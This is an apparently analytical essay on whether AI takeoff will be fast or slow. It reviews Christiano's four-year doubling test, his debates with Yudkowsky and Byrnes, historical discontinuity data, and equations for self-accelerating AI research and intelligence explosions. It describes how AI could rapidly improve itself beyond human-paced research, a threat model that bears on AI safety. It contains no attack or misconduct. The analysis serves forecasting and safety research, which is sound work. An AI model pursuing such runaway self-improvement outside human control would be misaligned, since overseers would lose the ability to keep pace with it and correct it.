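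He also said that Google alone might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and that chipmakers would bid up the prices of whatever they need. He didn't expect steel production to rise, and thought it might even fall as manufacturers switched to making computers. So parts of the economy could look ordinary during a slow takeoff.

Christiano concedes that a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing or able. The gradual takeoff he expects depends on people using each system about as soon as it becomes useful.

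### The doubling test at work

Christiano's test for slow takeoff is a doubling of world output over four years that finishes before the first one-year doubling begins. At present, as Astral Codex Ten notes, output doubles about every 25 years. Here are two invented histories that start from today's growth rate and reach the same explosive eighth year:

| Year | History A: growth | Output (start = 100) | History B: growth | Output (start = 100) |
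|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 6% | 109 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 10% | 120 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 15% | 138 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 25% | 173 | 5% | 118 |
| 6 | 40% | 242 | 10% | 130 |
| 7 | 70% | 411 | 40% | 182 |
| 8 | 110% | 863 | 110% | 382 |

History A counts as a slow takeoff because output more than doubles over years 3 to 6, from 109 to 242, and no twelve-month doubling begins until late in year 7. History B includes a year of 40% growth that everyone would have noticed, but it counts as a fast takeoff because output rises only from 109 to 182 over years 4 to 7, its best four-year stretch before the explosion.

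AI Impacts applied a general version of the test to history, checking whether world output had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found this only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this test, the Industrial Revolution was slow. A fast takeoff would therefore break a pattern about five thousand years old. But the pattern is limited evidence for a slow takeoff, because estimates of ancient output are very rough and the exceptions occurred when people took up farming, one of the few changes in history as large as the one people expect from AI.

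### What developers select for

Chimpanzees are the obvious counterexample to Christiano's second premise, since their brains share most of the human brain's design but they have had almost none of humans' impact. He replied that natural selection never favored usefulness in chimpanzees, because their survival depends little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. So it isn't surprising if some simple changes would make them much better at all three.

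Natural selection also has limits that companies don't share. It can't favor skills that only a creature's distant descendants will need. And it acts mainly on individuals, who gain very little by passing on what they know, even if their group gains a great deal. Christiano concluded that the quality being selected for improves gradually, while other qualities can change very fast. AI developers select for usefulness, so usefulness should improve gradually.

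Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended this reply in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* with an example about himself. Suppose he studies physics for years, then needs abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity and learns it far faster than a beginner would. A graph of his algebra ability would show a sudden leap, but only because he had been working on something else. If he had set out to learn algebra from the start, there would have been no leap.

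Yudkowsky answered that the human case shows that small additions can make a mind far more general, whatever natural selection favored. He argued that AI developers may find such an addition before any shallower system has spread through the economy. Christiano's reply weakens one piece of evidence for a jump but gives little evidence that progress will be smooth.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined the reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He split it into two questions: whether simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He put the chance of a yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second, and called the subject speculative.

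On the first question, Ngo noted that chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills but lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He considered three explanations:

- **Selection didn't favor cultural skills (45%).** This fits Christiano's reply best. Language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners have to trust what they hear.
- **Cultural skills aren't very useful to a creature that is otherwise well below human level (40%).** In that case usefulness itself rises abruptly, and selecting for it wouldn't have helped.
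- **Cultural skills are too complex for such a creature to acquire (15%).** Then AI might also gain important skills quickly once it has the abilities they depend on.

Some arithmetic supports the second explanation. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first mistake comes, on average, at the tenth learner. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. When accuracy is already high, a small gain makes a large difference to how much culture can build up. One reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that this was a good point.

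On the second question, he pointed out that researchers overlook things too. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons*. Neglect may matter more in AI than elsewhere because computing power keeps growing. If an insight works better with more computing power, then the longer researchers take to find it, the bigger the jump when they do. Developers may also fail to select for what they want. They can train an AI only on tasks they can measure, and then have to hope that the skills carry over, much as natural selection produced scientists while selecting for other traits.

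Shah answered that people don't need to be clever for Christiano's argument to work, as long as they keep judging AI systems by how useful they are. Another reader multiplied Ngo's two probabilities and asked why he hadn't become 85% confident that Christiano was wrong. Ngo replied that his post only countered a rebuttal to one piece of support for fast takeoff, and that this was too far from the original question to change his view much. He also suggested grouping Christiano and Yudkowsky as believers in fast takeoff and comparing both with Hanson, who expects AGI only to put the world on a steeper exponential curve.

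A later post, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives another argument against the comparison. Human progress sped up when people began to keep what earlier generations had learned. AI developers can't gain nearly as much that way, because training each leading model takes several times as much computing power as training the one before. If each takes ten times as much, all the earlier models together took about 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would add little.

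### How useful is a slightly worse AI?

Christiano's conclusion depends mostly on his second premise, which is difficult because "slightly" could refer to design or usefulness. An AI with a slightly worse *design* will very likely come first, but it may have little impact, as Yudkowsky's examples of nearly complete inventions suggest. If the AI is instead only slightly less *useful*, it has nearly as much impact by definition, but it might not come first. The claim that developers select for usefulness is meant to solve this problem. If companies judge every version by what it can do for customers, usefulness should improve in small steps along with design.

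Ngo, although he is arguing for the other side, mentions another reason to believe this. People can supply whatever abilities an AI lacks. An animal has to be good at everything its survival requires, but an AI that drafts contracts well and checks them badly is still valuable to a firm with a lawyer who can check them.

Investment also affects how smooth progress is. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a break in the trend. Christiano suspected that the trend would look normal if one plotted playing strength against research spending, because computer Go had moved from single programmers to a large, well-funded team. Sudden gains are easier where few people have tried. Christiano expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI, which would leave few easy gains for a newcomer.

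The premises don't specify how long the period lasts. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano wrote "before" as if it meant five years, when it could mean five days. The doubling test is passed only if an AI is good enough to double the world economy, firms adopt it widely despite regulation, and for four years nobody can use it, or anything else, to build an AI that ends the process early. Yudkowsky found this combination strangely specific.

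The earlier calculation, which adds AI's output to a constant human output, shows that he has a point. If AI's output doubles every nine months, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces about twice as much as people. By then, world output is already 2.8 times what it was four years before, so the takeoff is slow. If AI's output doubles every three months, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces 7% of the total, and world output has barely grown before then. Both paths are continuous. The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is a doubling time of roughly eight months, so Christiano's argument depends on both continuity and his estimate of about a year.

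### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano also relies on history, in which he thinks sudden leaps from a key insight are uncommon. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept expanding until 2020, offers a way to check this claim. The group began with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). It ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, chess programs and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

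AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a quantity had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention has since taken it to 800. The gain of 200 equals a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five, so it counts as a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". Because a jump means little if the earlier trend was irregular, the researchers also called a jump "robust" if they judged that it clearly departed from the trend.

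They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, far more than the handful the group had verified earlier. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends. The kind of measure made a great difference:

| What the trend measures | Trends | Jumps over 10 years | Large jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
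| A technical feature, such as the intensity of a light | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Christiano would predict roughly this pattern, in which features that are only part of what builders want jump often, while performance at the main job rarely does. However, the support is modest because the third row has only six trends.

Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, which is closer to a measure of overall value. Someone who tracked only cost-effectiveness would have missed one of the most consequential inventions of the century.

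A smooth trend can also produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. Airplanes had been improving since 1903, but none could fly nonstop across the Atlantic until 1919. The first to do so averaged 106 knots, which advanced the speed record for carrying a military payload across the ocean by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Fast takeoff would look much like this if AI had to reach some minimum level of generality before its other abilities mattered.

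The results also depend on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth had been *hyperbolic*, meaning that the growth rate kept rising. Christiano expects hyperbolic growth from AI, so he and a critic could disagree about whether the same advance was a leap.

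The study gives at best a loose upper limit on how often to expect jumps in AI, since the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. The two AI trends they examined, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition errors around 2012, each measure a single narrow skill, and neither had a jump of more than ten years' progress. Because nearly all the measures track what a technology can do, the study gives better evidence about Christiano's first premise than about his second, which concerns how much the world changes as a result.

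### Does a slow takeoff come sooner?

Christiano wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky replied that this follows only if superintelligence becomes reachable on the same date in both cases. He wrote that this date is "not a fixed point in time" because it depends on how intelligence scales, which is part of their disagreement. In the graph he considered correct, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, then climbs gradually and reaches the same height later.

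*For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off* defends a more careful version of Christiano's claim, which holds fixed the amount of research AGI requires. Suppose AGI takes 20 years of research at the pace people work without AI. In a sudden takeoff, weak AI gives no help and AGI arrives after 20 years. In a gradual takeoff, suppose research runs at the normal pace for five years, at 1.5 times the normal pace for the next five, and at 2.5 times the normal pace after that. Researchers complete 12.5 years' worth of work in the first ten years and the remaining 7.5 in three more, so AGI arrives after 13 years.

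Suppose that the person who expects a gradual takeoff also thinks AGI is twice as hard, requiring 40 years of research. With the same help from AI, AGI arrives after 21 years, later than in the sudden case. People who expect gradual progress often believe that each improvement in AI is hard, while people who expect a sudden takeoff often think one insight would be enough. So Yudkowsky's claim about what the two camps predict and the argument from fixed difficulty could both be right.

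The post was originally titled "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines", but its author changed the title after a reader called it very misleading. The reader accepted the version that holds difficulty fixed.

Besides holding the difficulty fixed, the argument assumes that useful AI speeds up AI research and that early commercial success doesn't draw researchers into work that brings AGI no closer. It also assumes that governments don't respond to a visibly changing world by slowing the research down. If they did, a gradual takeoff could come later than a sudden one of equal difficulty, because people would have had time to see it coming.

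Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling of economic output, so superintelligence that arrived next year in an ordinary economy and transformed it at once could not be a slow takeoff. In 2021, Yudkowsky asked him whether his prediction would change if "all hell" broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said his prediction would have been wrong if this meant machines enclosing the sun to collect its energy, rather than just a world that felt crazy.

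## Is it a flaw for a theory to predict nothing about the earlier period?

In 2023 Christiano complained that fast takeoff had become too hard to prove wrong. In *paulfchristiano's Shortform* on LessWrong, he restated the dispute as how much economic impact AI will have before it is powerful enough to double output every year. He expected general AI systems to be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. People who expect a fast takeoff expect less, but he couldn't get them to say how much less, and he wrote that their view "practically just says 'anything goes' until right at the end".

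Christiano guessed that large, general deep learning systems would bring in about $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion a year within another two or three years. Growth like this was compatible with fast takeoff, but slow takeoff more or less required it. Christiano thought that proponents of fast takeoff, Yudkowsky in particular, should admit that the growth counted against their view. Byrnes replied that it didn't count against his view at all, and the two argued at length.

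### What a billion dollars is worth as evidence

Nobody had given Christiano figures for fast takeoff, so he supplied his own. He supposed that AI's annual revenue just before explosive growth would be between $10 million, which he associated with "ten people in a basement", and $10 trillion, a little below what he expected himself. He spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each of the six tenfold steps in the range gets one sixth.

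Passing $1 billion uses up two of the six. On this version of the fast view, there was a one-in-three chance that explosive growth would begin before revenue reached $1 billion, which leaves a two-in-three chance of seeing that much revenue first. On the slow view it was practically certain. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, compares the two chances: 1 divided by 2/3 is 3/2. Whatever odds a person gave slow takeoff before, they should now be one and a half times as high. The later steps work the same way:

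| Revenue passes | Fast takeoff's chance of seeing this | Factor in favor of slow takeoff | Belief in fast takeoff, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2/3 | 1.5 | 40% | 86% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 33% | 82% |
| $100 billion | 1/3 | 3 | 25% | 75% |
| $1 trillion | 1/6 | 6 | 14% | 60% |

Each factor covers all the growth since $10 million, so the rows shouldn't be multiplied together.

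The last column shows why the argument persuades some people more than others. Someone who was 90% sure of fast takeoff would still favor it at $1 trillion. One participant in the thread argued on Yudkowsky's behalf that Yudkowsky could accept a factor of four and still have fast takeoff as his leading hypothesis. Christiano answered that a factor of two is about as much evidence as people normally get in messy disputes. Ten factors of two lower a person's confidence from 99.9% to 50%, so nobody should ignore a couple of them every few years.

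### How much depends on the even spread

The factors change a great deal if the probability is concentrated near the top of the range. If a believer in fast takeoff puts 90% of it between $1 trillion and $10 trillion and spreads the other 10% evenly over the five lower steps, passing $1 billion gives a factor of only 1.04, and passing $1 trillion a factor of 1.11. Almost all the evidence comes from the last step. The factor is 2.2 at $3.2 trillion, halfway along that step on the logarithmic scale, and reaching $10 trillion refutes this version of fast takeoff.

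Someone can get this result without being especially stubborn, because spreading the probability evenly over dollars instead of over tenfold steps also puts 90% of it above $1 trillion. A logarithmic scale is reasonable for someone who doesn't know even roughly how large the number is, but most of the early evidence comes from that choice of scale. Christiano accepted that a person who had concentrated the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion might make the whole revision in that range, but he wanted to know why they had concentrated it there.

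Byrnes objected to the bottom of the range. He said the translation industry was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using the Babel Fish website in the 1990s despite its bad translations. He thought it had long been obvious that AI of no special importance could do at least $1 billion of work, so passing that mark was no surprise on anyone's view. If the range starts at $1 billion, the first factor of 3/2 drops out, but the rest of the calculation still holds, giving a factor of 2 at $100 billion and 4 at $1 trillion.

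Christiano disagreed that it had been obvious. He thought nobody could have been sure in advance that a system trained to imitate human behavior would handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers.

The top of the range is also open to dispute. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so an AI industry earning $10 trillion would be less than a tenth of it, far short of the four-year doubling in Christiano's test. He offered to raise the limit to $100 trillion to be generous. That adds a seventh step, which lowers the factor to 1.4 at $1 billion, 2.3 at $100 billion and 3.5 at $1 trillion.

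Rising revenue can only favor slow takeoff, which makes the test seem unfair. Christiano acknowledged this and compared it to two people predicting the end of the world, where Alice says it will come at noon tomorrow and Bob says it could come at any moment before then. Every hour that passes quietly makes Bob's view less likely, and only the end itself can help him. The test is still fair, because Bob could have been proved right at any moment. On the even spread, a believer in fast takeoff had a one-in-three chance of being proved right before AI earned its first billion.

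This comparison is based on AI revenue, not on how many years have passed without AGI. One reader took Christiano to mean that Yudkowsky had thought AGI might have arrived by now, and that its absence was mild evidence for Christiano. Christiano said he wasn't sure their expected dates differed much, and that he himself had given transformative AI by 2023 about a 5% chance in 2010 and 2% in 2018. He claimed that Yudkowsky expected weak AI to have very little impact, so each increase in its impact was evidence against Yudkowsky. The reader instead understood Yudkowsky to mean that weak AI may be perfectly useful, but that AGI will probably arrive before weak AI has had time to change much.

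### Tritium

Byrnes mainly objected that Christiano shouldn't have assigned him a prediction about how much money language models would make. He expected AGI to come from a kind of algorithm that nobody had yet found, so he regarded language models as unrelated software rather than early versions of AGI.

Byrnes compared this to asking the law of conservation of energy for the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law doesn't give one. It would be a mistake to read it as implicitly predicting a value between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and then to count the actual half-life of about twelve years against the law. A physicist would use other parts of nuclear physics to find the half-life. Similarly, Byrnes would forecast AI revenue by looking at what current systems do, how they might improve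 and how large the markets are, without drawing on his belief in fast takeoff.

This is correct as a point about evidence. If a hypothesis doesn't assign a probability to an observation, that observation can't count against it. Spreading probability evenly over six orders of magnitude is a definite forecast, not a neutral way to express no opinion. It is harder to say whether fast takeoff resembles conservation of energy.

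Christiano argued that a person can hold any view about how AGI will work without predicting anything about earlier systems, but anyone who claims that takeoff will be fast is also predicting that earlier systems won't transform the world. If they do transform it before anyone builds AGI, then takeoff was slow, and AGI in Byrnes's sense may not be what matters most for reducing the risks of AI.

Byrnes and Christiano were using different definitions of a fast takeoff. Byrnes called a takeoff fast if the singularity, when AI progress runs away, comes less than two years after people widely know how AGI algorithms basically work. A long boom built on language models could come before that knowledge spreads without making his takeoff any slower. By Christiano's doubling test, the same history could be a slow takeoff. The tritium comparison therefore defends only Byrnes's claim about the two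 years, not the claim that the world will look ordinary when they begin.

Christiano saw one realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without predicting any limit on current systems. If AGI is coming very soon for independent reasons, weaker AI won't have time to grow large. In his forecast, revenue grows tenfold every two to three years, so going from $1 billion to $10 trillion takes eight to twelve years, and AGI would have to arrive before then. He thought that if Byrnes's median estimate for brain-like AGI was under ten years, most of their disagreement would be about that date.

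### Where would language models level off?

Byrnes conceded that he did hold a view about earlier systems. He didn't expect AI to change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution unless it differed in important ways from today's language models. But he didn't think $1 billion in revenue had much bearing on this. He suggested that an ordinary person would find it wild to hear that there was already direct evidence of language models growing into something bigger than electrification, airplanes, integrated circuits and the internet combined.

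He proposed a middle position in which language models eventually matter about as much as the internet, the automobile or the printing press, and then level off. That would be an enormous change by everyday standards, but he thought neither of his two reasons for caring whether takeoff is slow would necessarily apply. The first is that smaller failures might come early enough to teach people about the catastrophic ones. The second is that AGI might arrive in a world so altered that today's plans for it make no sense.

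Christiano accepted this as a coherent view and asked whether an impact of $10 billion, or of $100 billion, would count as evidence against it. He also asked, if all the probability lay between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, why an impact of $1 trillion would be possible but one ten times as large would not.

Another participant in the thread gave the most careful answer. Some people think there are two kinds of cognitive work, one that can grow into general intelligence and a weaker one that can't. Their theory doesn't predict revenue on its own, so to forecast it they have to add assumptions about how much the weaker kind can do and what customers will pay for it. When revenue is higher than they expected, they can drop those assumptions and still keep the distinction. They should doubt the distinction if a language model produces output that the weaker kind of thinking could not have produced.

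Christiano replied that he had seen only vague descriptions of the division and asked for a list of tasks that language models can't do. Without one, he thought, people could decide after each new achievement that it wasn't real thinking, and could keep doing so "through the end of days" if they were shameless enough.

Byrnes answered in terms of abilities rather than money. He wrote that language models are very good at recombining existing concepts, but much worse at inventing useful new ones, or at noticing and fixing contradictions in old ones, and then permanently learning the result so that they can build on it. They can do a little of this, but would go badly wrong if they kept doing it indefinitely. He expected them to level off where they "mainly assist rather than replace smart humans". He attributed this to basic limits in their architecture, which he didn't want to discuss, and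 added that he could be totally wrong.

The argument stopped at that point. Christiano had asked where the limit lies and why. Byrnes described the limit in terms of skills rather than dollars, and withheld most of his explanation for why it lies there. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, took the same position under the name "LLM plateau-ist" (LLM is short for large language model). He explained that if his ideas about the missing ingredient were right, publishing them could bring dangerous AI sooner. That is a respectable reason for silence, but it means readers can't check the argument for his conclusion.

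### Limited scope, hidden predictions and later changes

Christiano's complaint mixes three different charges, and they apply to different people.

Some theories cover only what happens after a threshold. Yudkowsky's account of returns on reinvestment describes what happens once AI drives its own improvement, and Byrnes's two years begin with a discovery he thinks is still to come. Neither theory is flawed for predicting nothing about the earlier period. People can still test them, though not with revenue. Byrnes's claim fails, for example, if researchers everywhere learn how to build AGI and are still struggling with it five years later. But someone who defends only such a theory can't cite an ordinary-looking economy as evidence for it, or use it to tell a government what to expect before the threshold.

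It is fair to criticize a theory for leaving a prediction about the earlier period unstated. Anyone who thinks AI below the threshold changes the world little is making a claim about the years before it, even if all their arguments concern the years after. The criticism applies to people who call themselves believers in fast takeoff but defend only the mechanism when revenue grows. It also applied to Byrnes's opening reply in 2023, until he said what he expected of language models. By 2025, he predicted outright in *Foom & Doom 1* that nobody would deploy the new kind of AI before takeoff. The criticism doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who openly forecast in 2021 that growth would stay at roughly 5% until the end.

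The most serious charge is that people change the theory to fit events. To prove it, a critic has to compare what someone claimed before the evidence came in with what they claimed afterward. One reader of the thread remembered Yudkowsky's circle warning for years that takeoff would arrive before narrow AI had much changed the world, and thought Yudkowsky had moved toward Christiano's view without admitting it. Another thought Yudkowsky had only become less certain about how much money weak AI could make, and had never claimed much certainty about that. In 2013 he admitted great uncertainty about early signs of competence, which gives some support to the second reading. But he was much firmer in 2021, when he treated trillions in AI revenue and spending as nearly ruled out. If revenue reaches the trillions with no takeoff, he can't fairly say his theory predicted nothing about the earlier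 period.

Byrnes openly revised his view. In 2023 he had allowed that language models might merely slow down, enough that another route to powerful AI would overtake them. In a June 2026 note added to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he regretted the word "plateau" and called it the product of sloppy thinking. He wrote that language models may keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others that are essential. He compared them to chess programs, which show no sign of leveling off, since each version of Stockfish crushes the one before, but which will never take over the world.

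Byrnes's revised view drops the expectation of a slowdown but keeps the conclusion. The conclusion isn't new, since he had described the missing abilities in 2023, but it is now harder to test. Language models could improve on every benchmark and earn more every year without contradicting the revised view, so any test depends on the list of things he says they will never do well. As long as that list is short and mostly private, Christiano's question about what would count against such a view has only a partial answer. A system built on language models that kept developing its own new concepts for months, without people correcting it, would be clear evidence against Byrnes's view.

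### What could have counted against slow takeoff?

Slow takeoff is also somewhat hard to disprove. If AI revenue had stayed at $2 billion after 2023, that would have been evidence against the idea that deep learning leads to transformative AI. It would have been little evidence against slow takeoff, because Christiano could have expected some later technology to produce the four-year doubling instead. He admitted it was unclear whether large deep learning systems were the right category to count. He and Byrnes could each have protected their theories by deciding that existing AI was the wrong kind, although Christiano named his category before the revenue arrived.

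Explosive growth that starts while AI earns much less than the tens of trillions he expected would be decisive evidence against his view. Like the evidence that would vindicate fast takeoff, it would appear only at the end of the earlier period.

Earlier evidence could come from AI's abilities growing faster than its economic impact. Slow takeoff implies that people put increasingly capable AI to profitable use without much delay, so very capable systems in an ordinary economy should count against it. Christiano named one such result in advance. In 2021 he and Yudkowsky bet on how soon an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. Christiano thought early success was less likely than Yudkowsky did, and wrote that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Two systems based on language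 models reached that standard in the summer of 2025, and he lost.

Going from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds on fast takeoff by about 2.3. On the even spread, AI revenue of $10 billion to $100 billion a year would multiply the odds on slow takeoff by two to three. With revenue in that range, anyone who accepted both of Christiano's figures would end up with roughly the odds they started with. Neither figure is precise enough to rely on heavily, but together they show that evidence can look one-sided when people count only revenue.

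Slow takeoff is easiest to test when someone combines it with a date. If explosive growth is to begin in 2030, world output has to double over the years 2026 to 2029. Each year of ordinary growth makes that combination less plausible. Someone who holds it can give up either the theory or the date, and unless they committed to the date in advance, they can always keep the theory and predict a later threshold.

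## Do models of self-accelerating AI research begin before full automation?

Anyone who describes an intelligence explosion with an equation has to choose a moment for it to start and put in definite values for that moment. This makes it easier to check whether the theory covers the years before the threshold. Most recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how new ideas raise productivity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the version for AI research:

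Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research work it does per unit of computing power. Ȧ is the rate at which A increases.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ measures how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, that takes four times as many, because they duplicate one another's work.
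- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.8 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls by 43% each time A doubles. When humans do all the research, the growth rate stays constant only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

AI changes this because it can be the labour as well as the product. If AI does all the research, then L = CA, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Putting this into the equation gives:

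Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, Ȧ is proportional to A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β. The growth rate of A falls over time if r is below 1 and stays the same if r is exactly 1. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and A becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field literally expects this to happen. They expect the equation to stop fitting reality before that date.

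Ord notes that L = CA assumes all the labour is AI labour. The equation therefore applies only from the threshold onward, when AI research is fully automated.

Other papers use the letter r for the ratio λ/β, often called the returns to research effort. The exponent and the ratio are both above 1 when λ is larger than β, but they aren't equal in general. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.25. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates of the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

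### What the earlier period supplies

When the exponent r is above 1, the time from the start of the model to its singularity is 1/((r − 1)g₀), where g₀ is the growth rate of A at the start. Suppose r is 1.2. If g₀ is 1 per year, a pace at which A doubles about every eight months, the singularity comes after 5 years. If g₀ is 2 per year, it comes after 2.5 years. Doubling the starting growth rate shortens the time by as much as raising r from 1.2 to 1.4. The model doesn't determine the starting growth rate, which depends on how much people and partly capable AI had already sped up research.

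These two cases follow the same curve from different starting points. A growth rate that starts at 1 per year reaches 2 per year halfway to the singularity, when A has increased 32-fold. So a forecaster who starts the model at full automation may be predicting years of acceleration that partial automation has already produced.

The starting values also determine whether progress jumps at the threshold. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If research labour rises from 5,000 people to the equivalent of 5 million, progress in the equation becomes 1,000 times as fast when λ is 1, and about 32 times as fast when λ is 0.5. Neither figure is a forecast, since researchers also need computing power for experiments.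 If the labour builds up over five years of partial automation, most of the speed-up comes before the threshold. If AI contributes nothing until it matches an expert, all of the speed-up comes at once. The same equation describes both cases, so it can't settle the dispute between fast and slow takeoff.

### How long a round takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Researchers find an improvement, build it into a new system and use that system to look for the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

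A singularity requires infinitely many rounds within a finite time, so the length of the rounds has to shrink toward zero. The AI theorist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. On the faster computers they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every round takes at least three months, at most 20 fit into five years, and A is still finite at the end, however much each round adds.

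Ord proves that a singularity requires the lengths of the rounds to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by an astronomical number. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

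He thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can shrink all the way to zero. Training a leading model can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result in a different model, where any fixed delay before an improvement helps with research, however short, prevents the singularity. Growth in their model is still faster than exponential. Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and then no faster, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

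Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. At first people do all the research, and A grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once research is fully automated and the rounds have stopped shrinking, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, A levels off as it approaches some limit. This account assumes that each round improves A by the same percentage, so nearly all of the rise in the growth rate happens while people are still doing part of the research. The equation with L = CA omits this period of partial automation.

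### People and AI together

Ord mentions that researchers can also model a mixture of human and AI labour, with AI's share growing as it becomes more efficient, and cites Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). But Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) groups that paper with Daniel Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), because both assume full automation when they work out the conditions for an explosion. They test whether progress would keep accelerating after that point and leave open how much it accelerates earlier.

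The simplest mixture adds the two kinds of labour, so L = H + CA, where H is the number of human researchers. If AI's share of total labour is s, a 1% rise in A raises total labour by s%, which raises the growth rate by λs%. The same rise in A also makes ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%. The growth rate therefore starts to rise by itself when s is greater than β/λ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, this happens when AI does more than 80% of the work.

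AI speeds up research well before then. At Bostrom's crossover, where AI does half of the work, research already runs twice as fast as it would without AI. But if the company hires nobody and buys no chips, the growth rate is still falling, by about 3% for each 10% rise in A. So "AI is accelerating AI research" can mean that progress is faster than it would be without AI, which is true as soon as AI helps at all. It can also mean that progress would keep speeding up with no additional people or chips, which in this example requires AI to multiply total research labour by five.

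That multiple depends heavily on the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues report ratios from 1.2 to 1.9, which give multiples from 6 down to 2.1. In practice companies keep hiring and buying chips, which makes the growth rate turn upward sooner. The calculation also treats an hour of AI work as a perfect replacement for an hour of human work. Chan and colleagues judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

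### Work that AI can't do yet

Real AI systems can do some research tasks and not others. In the simplest model of this, AI makes a share f of the work instant and leaves the rest unchanged. The remaining work takes 1 − f of the original time, so the speed-up can't be more than 1/(1 − f). If AI instantly does nine weeks' worth of a ten-week project, the project still takes one week, which is ten times as fast.

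This ceiling follows from assuming that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Researchers can partly avoid it by doing more of whatever has become faster. When code takes almost no time to write, a team can try five versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to try. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, allowed for this in a note about how much AI speeds up researchers. The note uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula from economics. It raises the amount of code and the amount of other work each to the power of its share of researchers' time, then multiplies the results. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time and becomes 20 times as fast. Research output becomes 1.6 times as large with fixed proportions and 3.3 times as large with the Cobb-Douglas formula, under which it would keep rising without limit as coding got faster.

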